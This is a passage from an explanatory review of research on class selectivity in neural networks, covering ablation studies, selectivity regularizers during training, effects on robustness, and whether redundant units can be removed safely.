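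When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was severe in networks trained with dropout. This happened because nearly all of the least informative neurons were in the first layer, and the second layer builds more specific features from their general ones. When each layer was ranked separately, removing informative or selective neurons generally did more damage than random removal, and removing the others generally did less.

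The reversal was clear only in ReLU networks without batch normalization, whereas the convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization by default. Another limit is that in the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing neurons with low Kullback-Leibler selectivity did more damage than random removal, possibly because this measure scores each neuron only on the class it separates best. If one class is very easy to recognize, many neurons may get a high score for that class, and a network that keeps only those neurons will classify the other classes poorly.

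Inactive neurons also account for some of the positive relationship. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. A neuron that never activates has no selectivity and no importance, so a layer with many such neurons will show a positive correlation even if selectivity is unrelated to importance among the active ones.

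Scores for individual neurons can also miss information that exists only in combinations. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off neurons in a task with two classes, where the first class occurs when exactly one neuron is on. The two neurons together determine the class, but neither provides any information about it alone. Both would therefore rank at the bottom, even though removing either one would lose all the information about the class. Amjad and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why their rankings did hardly better than chance in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks.

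Simpson's paradox can't fully explain Morcos and colleagues' result, because they also calculated the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative relationship in their CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, where selective feature maps mattered less than others in the same layer. There was no relationship in later layers.

### Early and late layers in larger networks

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found a negative relationship between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss after its removal in later layers as well. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, and focused on the two fully connected layers before the output, which have 4,096 units each. In the first of these layers, the Spearman correlation was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in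 VGG-19. In the second, it was only −0.09 and −0.10. They found similar negative correlations in every convolutional layer except the last in AlexNet and the second and last in VGG-19.

According to the paper's title, deleting selective units improves classification, but the improvement is tiny. In Kanda and colleagues' example, removing a highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051 percent. They measured loss only on the five images per class that the networks recognized best, so the result may not apply to difficult images. With so few images, chance alone can produce high selectivity scores. A unit unrelated to class would typically score at least 0.4 with five images per class, under the same assumptions that gave an index of 0.19 with 50. This helps explain why their example of an unselective unit has an index of 0.71.

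Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 units in AlexNet that were more selective than the median and whose removal lowered the total loss. Removing one of these units raised the loss on its preferred class and lowered it on the others. The decrease on the other classes follows from how they chose the units, because if the total loss falls while the loss on one class rises, the loss on the others must fall. The selection did not guarantee the increase on the preferred class, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that selective units help their own class.

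Researchers also removed many units at once, in varying proportions. The network did best when the layer kept both selective and unselective units, and worse when it kept only one kind. A negative correlation for single units therefore doesn't mean that a network could do without all of its selective units.

In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of how the effect varies with depth, using ten fully trained ResNet-50s. ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, numbered as modules 4 to 7. Within each module, they removed channels from most to least selective and compared the fall in accuracy with that from removing channels in random order. Removing selective channels did less damage than removing random ones in modules 4, 5 and 6, but more in module 7.

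Ranadive and colleagues describe both results as consistent with Morcos and colleagues, but the match for module 7 is only partial, since Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in later layers. The earlier study removed single units, whose effects may have been too small to show a pattern. Another possible factor is that module 7 contains several layers, and the later ones are more selective. If Ranadive and colleagues ranked the channels of the whole module together, removing the most selective ones first would mostly have affected the layers closest to the output. The difference from random removal might then be partly due to the channels' layer rather than their selectivity.

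| Study | Networks | Early and middle layers | Last layers before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues (2018) | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Selective units matter less | No relationship |
| Amjad and colleagues (2018) | Small, fully connected | Selective units usually matter more | Selective units usually matter more |
| Kanda and colleagues (2020) | AlexNet and VGG-19, ImageNet | Selective units matter less in most layers | Selective units matter slightly less |
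| Ranadive and colleagues (2023) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Selective units matter less | Selective units matter more |

The 2018 finding about the early layers of convolutional networks has therefore held up well across several architectures, for both single units and groups. Results for the last layers disagree, possibly because of differences in how much of the network comes after the units. In a ResNet-50, a single layer of weights turns the output of module 7 into class scores, so a channel that responds to one class can contribute directly to that class's score. In AlexNet, another hidden layer follows the fully connected layer with the correlation of −0.43.

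### Selective and active units

In 2022, Hayne and colleagues proposed that selectivity alone predicts so little because it matters mainly in units that are also highly active. For each class, they measured a unit's selectivity as its mean activation on that class minus its mean activation on the others. They divided each layer into four levels of selectivity and split each level by average activity into four, which gave 16 groups of equal size. Then they ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

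Removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. In AlexNet, the damage dropped sharply for neighbouring groups. Removing the top group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of the correct answer by nearly 300 places on pictures of bookcases. The effect varied greatly between classes, however. For juncos, a kind of small bird, removing any one group from any layer lowered the rank by no more than 60 places. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing several other groups also did damage.

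A study that ranks units by selectivity alone would average these units, whose removal is very damaging, with selective but weakly active ones, whose removal does little. The correlation between selectivity and damage would then be weak even though some selective units are vital. This is especially likely with the class selectivity index, because it doesn't measure how active a unit is.

The effect of activity is partly arithmetic, because setting a unit to zero changes the next layer's input by the unit's activation times its outgoing weight. Removing a more active unit therefore usually causes a larger change. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but activity partly measures the size of the intervention, not just the unit's role.

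Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify a class from the activations of each group of units. The classifier did well with units that respond strongly to the class. It also did well with units that respond much more to other classes, because low activity in those units is evidence for the class too. But removing this second kind of unit did not affect how well the network recognized the class. The network may therefore not use all the information that a researcher can read from its units.

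### Large weights

The size of a filter's weights is a simpler predictor than selectivity of how much accuracy falls when the filter is removed, and computing it requires no images. Engineers who shrink networks often remove the filters with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. In their AlexNet trained on Places, Zhou and colleagues found that removing filters with a larger L1 norm caused a greater loss of accuracy, both overall and for the worst-affected class. No other property they tested predicted both losses, and selectivity predicted only the loss for the worst-affected class.

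This fits the observation by Morcos and colleagues that selective filters in their CIFAR-10 network tended to have smaller weights. They used it as indirect evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of a filter's importance, reasoning that if the weight norm predicts importance and selectivity doesn't rise with the norm, selectivity is unlikely to predict importance well.

The norm isn't a reliable guide to a unit's importance in every network, though. Rescaling a unit changes its norm but not its importance, and batch normalization cancels out the size of a filter's weights. The AlexNet in which Zhou and colleagues found the correlation had no batch normalization.

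*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* questions whether large weights are important, but it ranks individual weights rather than whole filters. It compares the largest 10 percent of weights with the 10 percent whose removal most reduces accuracy, in LeNet-5 (a small early convolutional network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The overlap was at most about 25 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Size therefore carries some information about importance, but at least about three quarters of the most important weights are not among the largest. In the ResNets, removing a single weight changes accuracy so little that the ranking by importance is mostly noise, and the paper describes the overlap as most reliable for small networks such as LeNet-5.

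Changing many weights together gave clearer results. Adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 45 points, while adding it to a random tenth lowered accuracy by 6 points. When the experimenters set the largest tenth to zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs, both ResNets stayed at about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Most of this lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1 percent. Retraining restored accuracy almost completely after other bands within the top tenth were removed.

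These results don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. A filter with thousands of moderately large weights can have a high norm without containing any of the very largest ones, and removing a whole filter differs from removing one of its connections. Settling whether the norm predicts a unit's importance in modern networks would require ablating whole filters in networks with and without batch normalization.

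### Predictors that take the output into account

Selectivity, activity and weight size don't account for how the network uses a unit's output. Some recent studies use measures that do, and these measures tend to identify the important units more reliably.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) scores each neuron in a language model for its impact on a given input, then switches off 28 neurons, about 0.006 percent of the total. Performance fell by 17.8 percent when these were the neurons whose impact differed most between examples of a target task and random text. Switching off the 28 neurons with the highest average impact, or 28 random ones, made almost no difference. Selectivity predicts damage well in this case, but it is measured from a neuron's impact rather than its activation.

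Dravid and colleagues tested the neurons that recur across independently trained models. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, zeroing the 2,672 recurring neurons out of 36,864 harmed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. In vision models, recurring neurons become more selective as models grow. The ablation experiment can't confirm that selectivity makes recurring neurons important, however, because it compared them with the rest and didn't compare selective neurons with unselective ones.

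The most direct comparison comes from Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*. They studied a transformer that reconstructs missing parts of radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. The model has 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle even when parts of the image are hidden. Singh and Krishna gave the model a noisy image and reset chosen neurons to their activations on a clean version, rather than removing them. They then measured how much of the lost reconstruction quality this restored.

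Resetting the 36 selective neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5 percent. They also scored each neuron $i$ in the first of the model's fully connected blocks by

$$s_i = \sum_t \left(a^{C}_{it} - a^{S}_{it}\right)\frac{\partial r^{S}}{\partial a^{S}_{it}}$$

Here $a^C_{it}$ and $a^S_{it}$ are the neuron's activations on patch $t$ of the clean and noisy images, and $r^S$ is the quality of the reconstruction from the noisy image. The score estimates how much this quality would improve if the neuron returned to its clean activation. A neuron whose activation changes a lot still scores zero if the output doesn't depend on it.

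Resetting the 64 neurons with the highest scores recovered 44.1 percent of the lost quality on new images. On a second set of images, resetting them recovered 44.7 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for the 64 neurons in the same block whose activations changed most under speckle and at most 5.1 percent for random sets. In deeper layers, with equal numbers of neurons reset, choosing them by score recovered 18.8 percent, while choosing them by selectivity gave a recovery of −3.1 percent.

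On clean images, fixing the 64 neurons at their mean values reduced the correlation between the reconstructed and true images by 0.042, while fixing comparable sets of neurons reduced it by less than 0.002. The experiment also tested whether the selective neurons were involved indirectly, by changing in response to the 64 that had been reset. When Singh and Krishna held all 36 selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5 percent of the improvement remained. Speckle is a type of noise, not an image class, and this model is not a convolutional classifier, so the exact figures don't carry over to class selectivity.

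## What happens when training raises or lowers selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Removing a unit selective for waterfalls might halve a network's accuracy on waterfalls because the later layers learned to use that unit. But a network that never had such a unit might recognize waterfalls just as well from several less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training and compared the trained networks.

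### A selectivity term in the loss

The class selectivity index is differentiable, so Leavitt and Morcos could add it to the loss that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. The second term, the selectivity regularizer, contains $\mu_{SI}$, the selectivity index averaged first over the $U_l$ units in each convolutional layer and then over the $L$ layers. Averaging over all units at once would give the wide late layers too much weight. For example, if a layer of 10 units has a mean of 0.2 and a layer of 90 units has a mean of 0.6, the average over units is 0.56, while the average over layers is 0.4.

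A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity, a positive $\alpha$ rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. The size of $\alpha$ sets how much selectivity counts relative to classification. At $\alpha = -1$, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, enough to offset a 12 percent fall in the probability the network assigns to the correct class on every image.

During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each batch of images, which had about 20 images per class for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and 26 for CIFAR-10. They trained every setting 20 times and then measured selectivity on the whole test set.

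### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

Lowering selectivity did little harm, and in one network it helped:

| Network | Mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.09 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.01 | Fell by about 2 points |
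| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.07 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.03 | Fell by about 1 point |

In the ResNet18, every value of $\alpha$ tested between −0.1 and −2.5 improved accuracy, and −1 improved it most. Accuracy returned to its normal level at −3 and fell steadily beyond −3.5.

A unit with an index of 0.01 responds on average only 2 percent more strongly to its top class than to the others. A network can evidently classify CIFAR-10 images quite well with units like this. One reason may be that the index uses the average over a feature map. An edge detector can have the same average for every class and still pass on the locations of edges for later layers to use.

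This is strong evidence that networks don't need much class selectivity, at least as the index measures it. The evidence that normal levels are harmful is weaker, because only the ResNet18 improved. The penalty may have helped simply by limiting overfitting, as many penalties do. Leavitt and Morcos don't compare it with, say, stronger weight decay.

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested. In the ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25 percent at $\alpha = 5$.

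Leavitt and Morcos checked whether accuracy fell because units were shutting down. The ResNet20 developed many dead units, which reduce a network's capacity. Replacing the ReLU with a version that lets some negative values through eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed at high $\alpha$. The units also don't appear to have reached a high index by responding to very few images, as the rare-cat unit does. At $\alpha = 0.7$, when the ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its units were still active on more than 80 percent of images.

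A simpler explanation might be that the regularizer rewards features that early layers can't make good use of. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, which seldom identify a class, so pushing it towards one class probably makes it a worse detector of edges or colours. This would fit the results of applying the regularizer to only part of the network:

- Lowering selectivity in the first three layers improved the ResNet18 and had little or no effect on the ResNet20.
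- Lowering it in the last three layers improved the ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of $\alpha$, and made the ResNet20 worse.
- Raising it in either place made both networks worse.

Selectivity therefore seems less useful in early layers than in late ones, which agrees with most of the ablation results for convolutional networks. The harm from raising selectivity in the last three layers is harder to explain, because the output layer that follows them has to be class-selective.

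In a post about this research, Meta AI (2020) concluded that networks naturally learn as much selectivity as they can without hurting performance. This fits the ResNet20 fairly well but not the ResNet18, which normally learned enough selectivity to hurt its performance.

### Whether selectivity moved to combinations of units

The regularizer acts on single units, so training could satisfy it by spreading selectivity over several units. Suppose unit $a$ has an activation of 1 on cats and 0 on dogs, and unit $b$ the reverse, so both have a selectivity index of 1. If training replaced them with $u = 2a + b$ and $v = a + 2b$, each new unit would have activations of 2 and 1, and an index of only 0.33. But the next layer could still recover the cat unit exactly, because $2u - v = 3a$.

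Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with a weighted version of CCA, expressed as a distance that is 0 when two layers differ only by reversible linear mixing of their units. Because networks trained from different random starts always differ somewhat, they used the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 networks trained with the same negative $\alpha$ as a baseline. They compared these with the 400 distances between those networks and 20 trained normally. If the penalty only mixed the units, the two sets of distances should be about the same. The distances to normal networks were larger for every negative $\alpha$ tested, except −0.1 in the ResNet18, and they grew as the penalty became stronger.

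CCA shows that the layers differ by more than mixing, but not that the difference is a loss of selectivity. As a second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest mean selectivity index. They ran the search on validation images and measured the resulting index on test images. The highest selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty became stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in individual units.

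The paper calls this value an upper bound, but it isn't a strict one because the search could have missed a better rotation. The index also requires non-negative activations, so the paper subtracts each combination's lowest value. As a result, one image with an unusually low value can reduce a combination's score.

In the last two convolutional layers of both networks, however, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed with $\alpha$. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the regularizer is limited in these layers because they are so close to the output. In a ResNet, the class scores are weighted sums of the last convolutional layer's averaged feature maps, so any accurate ResNet must have class-selective combinations of those maps. In these layers, the penalty may have moved much of the selectivity from individual units into combinations of units instead of removing it.

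A network could also lower the index by adding a constant to each unit's activations and canceling it in the next layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because added constants don't affect CCA, which still showed a difference. The penalty also lowered precision, which depends only on the order of a unit's activations, so adding a constant doesn't change it.

### Selectivity over the course of training

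If networks can do without most of their selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. Ranadive and colleagues looked for an answer in the early stages of training. They saved ResNet-50 every 1,000 batches and found that selectivity had already surged in all four modules after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, only modules 6 and 7 showed the surge, possibly because these networks have fewer layers and far fewer channels.

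All three networks ended up with similar selectivity: about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. Selectivity generally increased with depth, but within module 4 of the ResNet-50, the later layers were less selective than the earlier ones.

Ranadive and colleagues then ablated channels at different points in training. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to a range of 0 to 100 so they could compare a barely trained network with a finished one. In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later on, while the damage from removing random channels stayed about the same. The pattern was less clear in module 5. But in all three modules, removing random channels did more damage at every epoch than removing the most selective ones.

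The main experiment used Leavitt and Morcos's regularizer on modules 4 to 6, with $\alpha = -20$ and different starting points. The results were:

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Accuracy much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5 onward | Accuracy close to normal |
| Only during the first four epochs | Accuracy back to normal by about epoch 20 |

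Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is critical during the first epoch, and that the selective units in early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from that phase. The last row weakens the first conclusion, because a network that missed the surge could still catch up once the penalty ended. Lasting damage occurred only when the penalty applied throughout training.

Another possible explanation is the size of the penalty. With $\alpha = -20$ and a mean index of 0.25, it adds 5 to the loss, compared with a classification loss of 6.9 for a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. A penalty that large might disrupt a network that has learned nothing yet, whatever property it penalizes. Weaker penalties from epoch 0 did less harm, and at $\alpha = -1$ there was hardly any difference from normal training. An equally strong penalty on something unrelated to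 class would help separate the two explanations, but Ranadive and colleagues don't report one.

The regularizer also may not isolate class selectivity well on ImageNet. Ranadive and colleagues trained with batches of 256 images. A random batch of that size contains about 226 of the 1,000 classes, and nearly nine in ten of those have only one image. If they computed the index on each batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, most of the "class means" were activations on single images. A unit with no class preference could then easily have an index of about 0.7, and the penalty would discourage units from responding differently to different images, whatever their class. Selectivity did fall when they measured it on the 50,000 validation images, but other kinds of variation may have fallen too.

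Raising selectivity with positive values of $\alpha$ made the network worse, even when done only during a single early epoch. Both kinds of intervention also made the network predict a few classes too often in the first epochs, although this result comes from just two networks.

Leavitt and Morcos's own training times also suggest that changing selectivity can interfere with learning. Their ResNet18 normally took 35 epochs to reach 95 percent of its highest accuracy, but took up to 51 with $\alpha$ between −2 and 1. Their ResNet20 showed no clear slowdown over a similar range.

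### Similarity between early and late layers

Ranadive and colleagues propose that early layers become class-selective because a ResNet is almost linear when training begins. Class-selective features in an early module could then pass through the shortcuts to the output with little change, giving the network a crude but quick way to start classifying. As the later modules learn a better way to classify, selectivity in the early ones would no longer be necessary.

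They tested this by using CKA to compare module 4 with module 7 and with the final fully connected layer in six networks. Similarity was high for the first few epochs, then fell and stayed low for the rest of training. This fits the proposal, but similar layers don't prove that a network is nearly linear. A more direct test would measure how well a linear function of the image predicts the class scores at each epoch.

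CKA compares whole layers, while RS compares units within one layer, so either can be high when the other is low. If module 7 passed on the output of module 4 unchanged, their CKA would be 1, but every unit could still be the strongest in its layer on its own preferred image and so have an RS of 0. If a layer instead consisted of 64 copies of one unit, each with a slightly larger output than the last, its average RS would be about 0.49, but its CKA with another layer could be close to 0. The CKA results therefore don't show whether the selective units of the first epochs had substitutes in their own layers.

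### Corrupted and adversarial images

Lower selectivity also makes networks more robust to some kinds of altered images and less robust to others. A 2020 workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, reported this first, and Leavitt and Morcos followed it with a fuller study. They took networks trained with the regularizer and tested them on images corrupted by distortions such as blur and noise. At $\alpha = -2$, accuracy on these images rose from 13.5 to 17 percent, a relative gain of about a quarter. The regularizer's best relative gain on clean Tiny ImageNet images was about 4 percent.

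The result was the opposite for adversarial images: the higher a network's selectivity, the harder it was to fool. An attacker makes these images by using the network's own gradients to find small pixel changes that produce a wrong answer.

Leavitt and Morcos base their explanation on the gradient of each unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which varies more from image to image and from unit to unit in highly selective networks. In less selective networks, units take part more consistently, which gives an attacker more to exploit. The same property could help against random noise. In a simple model where a class score is the average of 100 units and noise disturbs each one independently, the disturbance to the score is only a tenth as large as the disturbance to one unit. Averaging offers no protection against an attacker, who can push all 100 units in the same direction.

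Training a network to be robust also changes its selectivity. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered images to make it robust to corruption, lowered selectivity, while training on adversarial images raised it. Neither method targets selectivity, so the link between selectivity and robustness isn't limited to networks trained with the regularizer. These results alone don't show that the change in selectivity caused the robustness, though.

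A later study, *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), seems to conflict with this finding. It found that models using monosemantic features, which each respond to one consistent concept, handled noisy inputs better than models using features that mix unrelated concepts. Both findings can be true, because a monosemantic feature need not be class-selective. A unit that responds only to stripes is monosemantic, but zebras, tigers and some fish all activate it, so its class selectivity index may be fairly low.

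### Larger and newer vision models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a large vision transformer. One obstacle is the number of classes. Leavitt and Morcos left regularization with many classes as an open problem, and matching the 20 or so images per class in their Tiny ImageNet batches would take batches of about 20,000 ImageNet images.

*IRIS* (2026) tracks orientation selectivity, the preference for edges with a particular tilt, during the training of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, without manipulating it. The early layers, which are the most orientation-selective, develop this preference very early in training, while deeper layers gradually lose it. In Ranadive and colleagues' ResNet-50, by contrast, the early and middle layers lost class selectivity within a few epochs. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies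 measure different properties, but they suggest that one account of how selectivity develops may not cover every kind.

Dravid and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why large models might develop selective neurons. They assume that a model has more useful features to represent than neurons to represent them with, and that the importance of the feature ranked $r$ falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron represents that feature, as a ratio of signal to interference. Making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns, and the total of all the $s_r$ has a limit proportional to the number of neurons. The best allocation is then

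$$s_r = \max\left(\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

where $r_0$ is a cutoff that rises with the number of neurons. With $\beta = 1.5$ and a cutoff of 100, the most important feature scores 999, the 25th scores 7, and every feature from the 100th onward scores 0. The most important features therefore get nearly clean neurons of their own, and the rest share.

According to this theory, selective neurons use limited space efficiently, so suppressing them should hurt a model's performance. Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18 improved instead, but the theory concerns features in general, and many useful features, such as edges and textures, don't belong to one class. Dravid and colleagues haven't derived how that space is allocated from how gradient descent trains a network, which they describe as an important next step.

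## Whether replaceable units are unimportant

Selective units in the early layers of convolutional networks tend to matter less than other units, and Chen and colleagues explain this by proposing that other units can replace them. Their argument goes like this:

1. In early layers, selective units have high RS.
2. If a unit has high RS, many other units in its layer have the same representation.
3. If other units have the same representation, the network loses little when it loses the unit.
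4. Selective units in early layers are therefore unimportant.

They apply the same reasoning to unselective units, whose RS is low. These units should be hard to replace, so removing them should harm the network's performance. In deeper layers, where RS and selectivity are less closely related, a unit's selectivity should be a poor predictor of its importance.

The conclusion agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found when they ablated early units in a CIFAR-10 network. The networks are also similar, since the four layers of Chen and colleagues' small network have the same numbers of 3-by-3 filters as the first four layers of Morcos and colleagues' network. But Chen and colleagues report no ablations and never compare a unit's RS with its importance, so the link between the two depends entirely on the argument.

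### From two correlations to a third

Suppose that RS does predict importance. Its correlation with selectivity still leaves a lot of room for different relationships between selectivity and importance. If $r_{SR}$ is the correlation between selectivity and RS, and $r_{RI}$ the correlation between RS and importance, the correlation between selectivity and importance must lie in the range

$$r_{SR}\,r_{RI} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{SR}^2)(1-r_{RI}^2)}$$

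This also holds for Spearman correlations. With $r_{SR} = 0.6$ and $r_{RI} = -0.6$, the correlation between selectivity and importance can range from −1 to 0.28, so selective units could be less important than others or slightly more important.

If RS and selectivity are unrelated ($r_{SR} = 0$), the correlation between selectivity and importance can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, so selectivity could still be a strong predictor of importance. Selectivity would be irrelevant in deep layers only if RS alone determined importance there. Ranadive and colleagues found evidence against this in ResNet-50s, where removing selective channels from the last module did more damage than removing random ones.

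### Selective units on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and RS in the VGG16 trained on ImageNet, so the claim that selective units have high RS does not hold for that network. Yet selective units also tend to matter less in networks trained on ImageNet. Kanda and colleagues found this in most convolutional layers of VGG-19, a version of VGG16 with three more layers, and Ranadive and colleagues found it in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50.

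Replaceability, at least as RS measures it, is therefore probably not the general reason selective units matter less. This is not conclusive, because nobody seems to have measured RS and importance in the same ImageNet network. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to rely on a single metric to understand a network's internal representations.

### Stronger responses and shared information

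In Chen and colleagues' example, the units that respond more strongly than the selective unit also have their own features, which can make them worse substitutes.

Suppose the target unit responds to stripes, and a second unit responds more strongly to stripes and also to spots. The second unit counts as a substitute, but it can't distinguish a zebra from a leopard. If a third unit responds to stripes and grids, the second and third are active together only for stripes. The layer then still contains the target's information, but later layers have to combine two units to use it.

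Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse here: how many neurons provide a piece of information by themselves, and how many neurons the layer can't lose without losing that information. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the activations of a layer's neurons and $Y$ the class. The average degree of redundancy $\bar r$ and the average degree of vulnerability $\bar v$ are

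$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}$$

where $X_{-i}$ means all the neurons except $i$. The numerator of $\bar v$ adds up what each neuron reveals about the class that all the others together do not.

If three on-off neurons are all copies of the class label, $\bar r$ is 3 and $\bar v$ is 0. Suppose instead that the class depends on whether an odd number of the neurons are on, and all combinations are equally common. Then no neuron is informative by itself but all three are necessary, so $\bar r$ is 0 and $\bar v$ is 3. If one neuron has all the information about the class and the other two have none, both measures are 1.

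Both measures can also be 0. This happens when any two of three neurons are enough to determine the class but one alone gives no information about it. In roughly the same way, any two points on a straight line determine its slope, but a single point doesn't. A layer like this can lose any one neuron without losing information about the class, even though no single neuron can substitute for another. RS and correlations between pairs of units could miss this kind of replaceability.

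### Copies that a network can't spare

Even a perfect copy doesn't guarantee that a network can lose a unit safely. Casper and colleagues prove this by constructing networks in which units are redundant but not prunable, or prunable but not redundant. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations $u$ and whose output is $\theta^T u$, where $\theta$ contains the outgoing weights. They then double the layer's width in three ways that leave the output exactly the same:

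| Activations | Outgoing weights | More redundant units? | More prunable units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and a copy of $u$ | $\theta$ and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| $u$ and unrelated activations $v$ | $\theta$ and 0 | No | Yes |
| $u$ and a copy of $u$ | $\frac{1}{2}(\theta+b)$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-b)$ | Yes | No |

The constant $b$ in the last row can be as large as we like. For a single unit with $\theta = 1$ and $b = 9$, the two copies have outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Together they act as one unit with a weight of 1. If both have an activation of 2, they contribute 10 and −8, for a total of 2. Removing the first copy changes the total to −8, and removing the second changes it to 10, so the output is badly wrong either way.

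In the second row, by contrast, the added units have no substitutes because they are unlike any others in the layer. But their outgoing weights are 0, so removing them all does not change the network's output. Replaceability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a unit to be unimportant.

A network can always do without a linearly redundant unit if someone adjusts the remaining weights. Let $A$ be the matrix of the layer's activations, with one row per image, and $W$ its outgoing weights. If $A'$ contains only the units that remain, Casper and colleagues compute the new weights as

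$$W' = A'^{-1}_L A W$$

where $A'^{-1}_L$ is the left inverse of $A'$. For the two copies, this gives the remaining unit a weight of 5 − 4 = 1. An ordinary ablation skips this step. It tests whether the existing later layers can cope without the unit, not whether a suitable set of weights exists.

Weight decay makes the extreme case unlikely. Weights of 5 and −4 have a sum of squares of 41, while two weights of 0.5 give the same total with a sum of squares of only 0.5. With equal weights, removing one of two copies halves their combined contribution, and removing one of ten reduces it by a tenth. In networks trained with weight decay, a unit with more copies should therefore usually matter less, as Chen and colleagues assume, although having a single substitute doesn't make a unit harmless to remove.

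### Width and initialization

To see how common these units are in trained networks, Casper and colleagues trained several architectures at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They measured redundancy with principal component analysis. To measure prunability, they switched off random units and estimated how many a network could lose before its predicted labels changed for 20 percent of the test images. Counting changed labels is stricter than measuring accuracy, because a network can keep the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

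In convolutional layers, the redundancy measure treats a whole feature map as one unit, while the prunability measure counts each position in a map as a separate unit. The prunability results therefore don't show how many whole feature maps a network can lose.

In most cases, doubling a network's width more than doubled, on average, its numbers of prunable and redundant units. The exceptions were the number of redundant units in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the number of prunable units in ResNet-56s trained on random labels. Casper and colleagues calculate that both numbers should exactly double in untrained networks, so the extra growth seems to come from training.

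The number of non-redundant units increased too. For example, if a layer of 64 units has 20 redundant ones, and doubling the layer's width multiplies that number by 2.5, the wider layer has 50 redundant units out of 128. The redundant share rises from 31 to 39 percent, but the number of non-redundant units also rises, from 44 to 78.

The number of redundant units also grew in networks that had memorized random labels, so having many is not a sign that a network has learned something that applies to new images.

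The result most relevant to Chen and colleagues' argument comes from AlexNets that differed only in width and in the variance of their random starting weights. At one variance, widening the networks made them much more robust to losing random units but only slightly increased the correlations between units. At another, widening increased the correlations much more but improved robustness much less. Widening did not reduce accuracy in either case. We would expect the opposite pattern if similarity between units were the main reason that networks can tolerate losing them.

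These AlexNets had no weight decay, so the constructions with large opposing weights may be more realistic for them than for most networks. However, adding weight decay, dropout or data augmentation to AlexNets only modestly changed how either type of unit increased with width.

### Predicting damage from unique information

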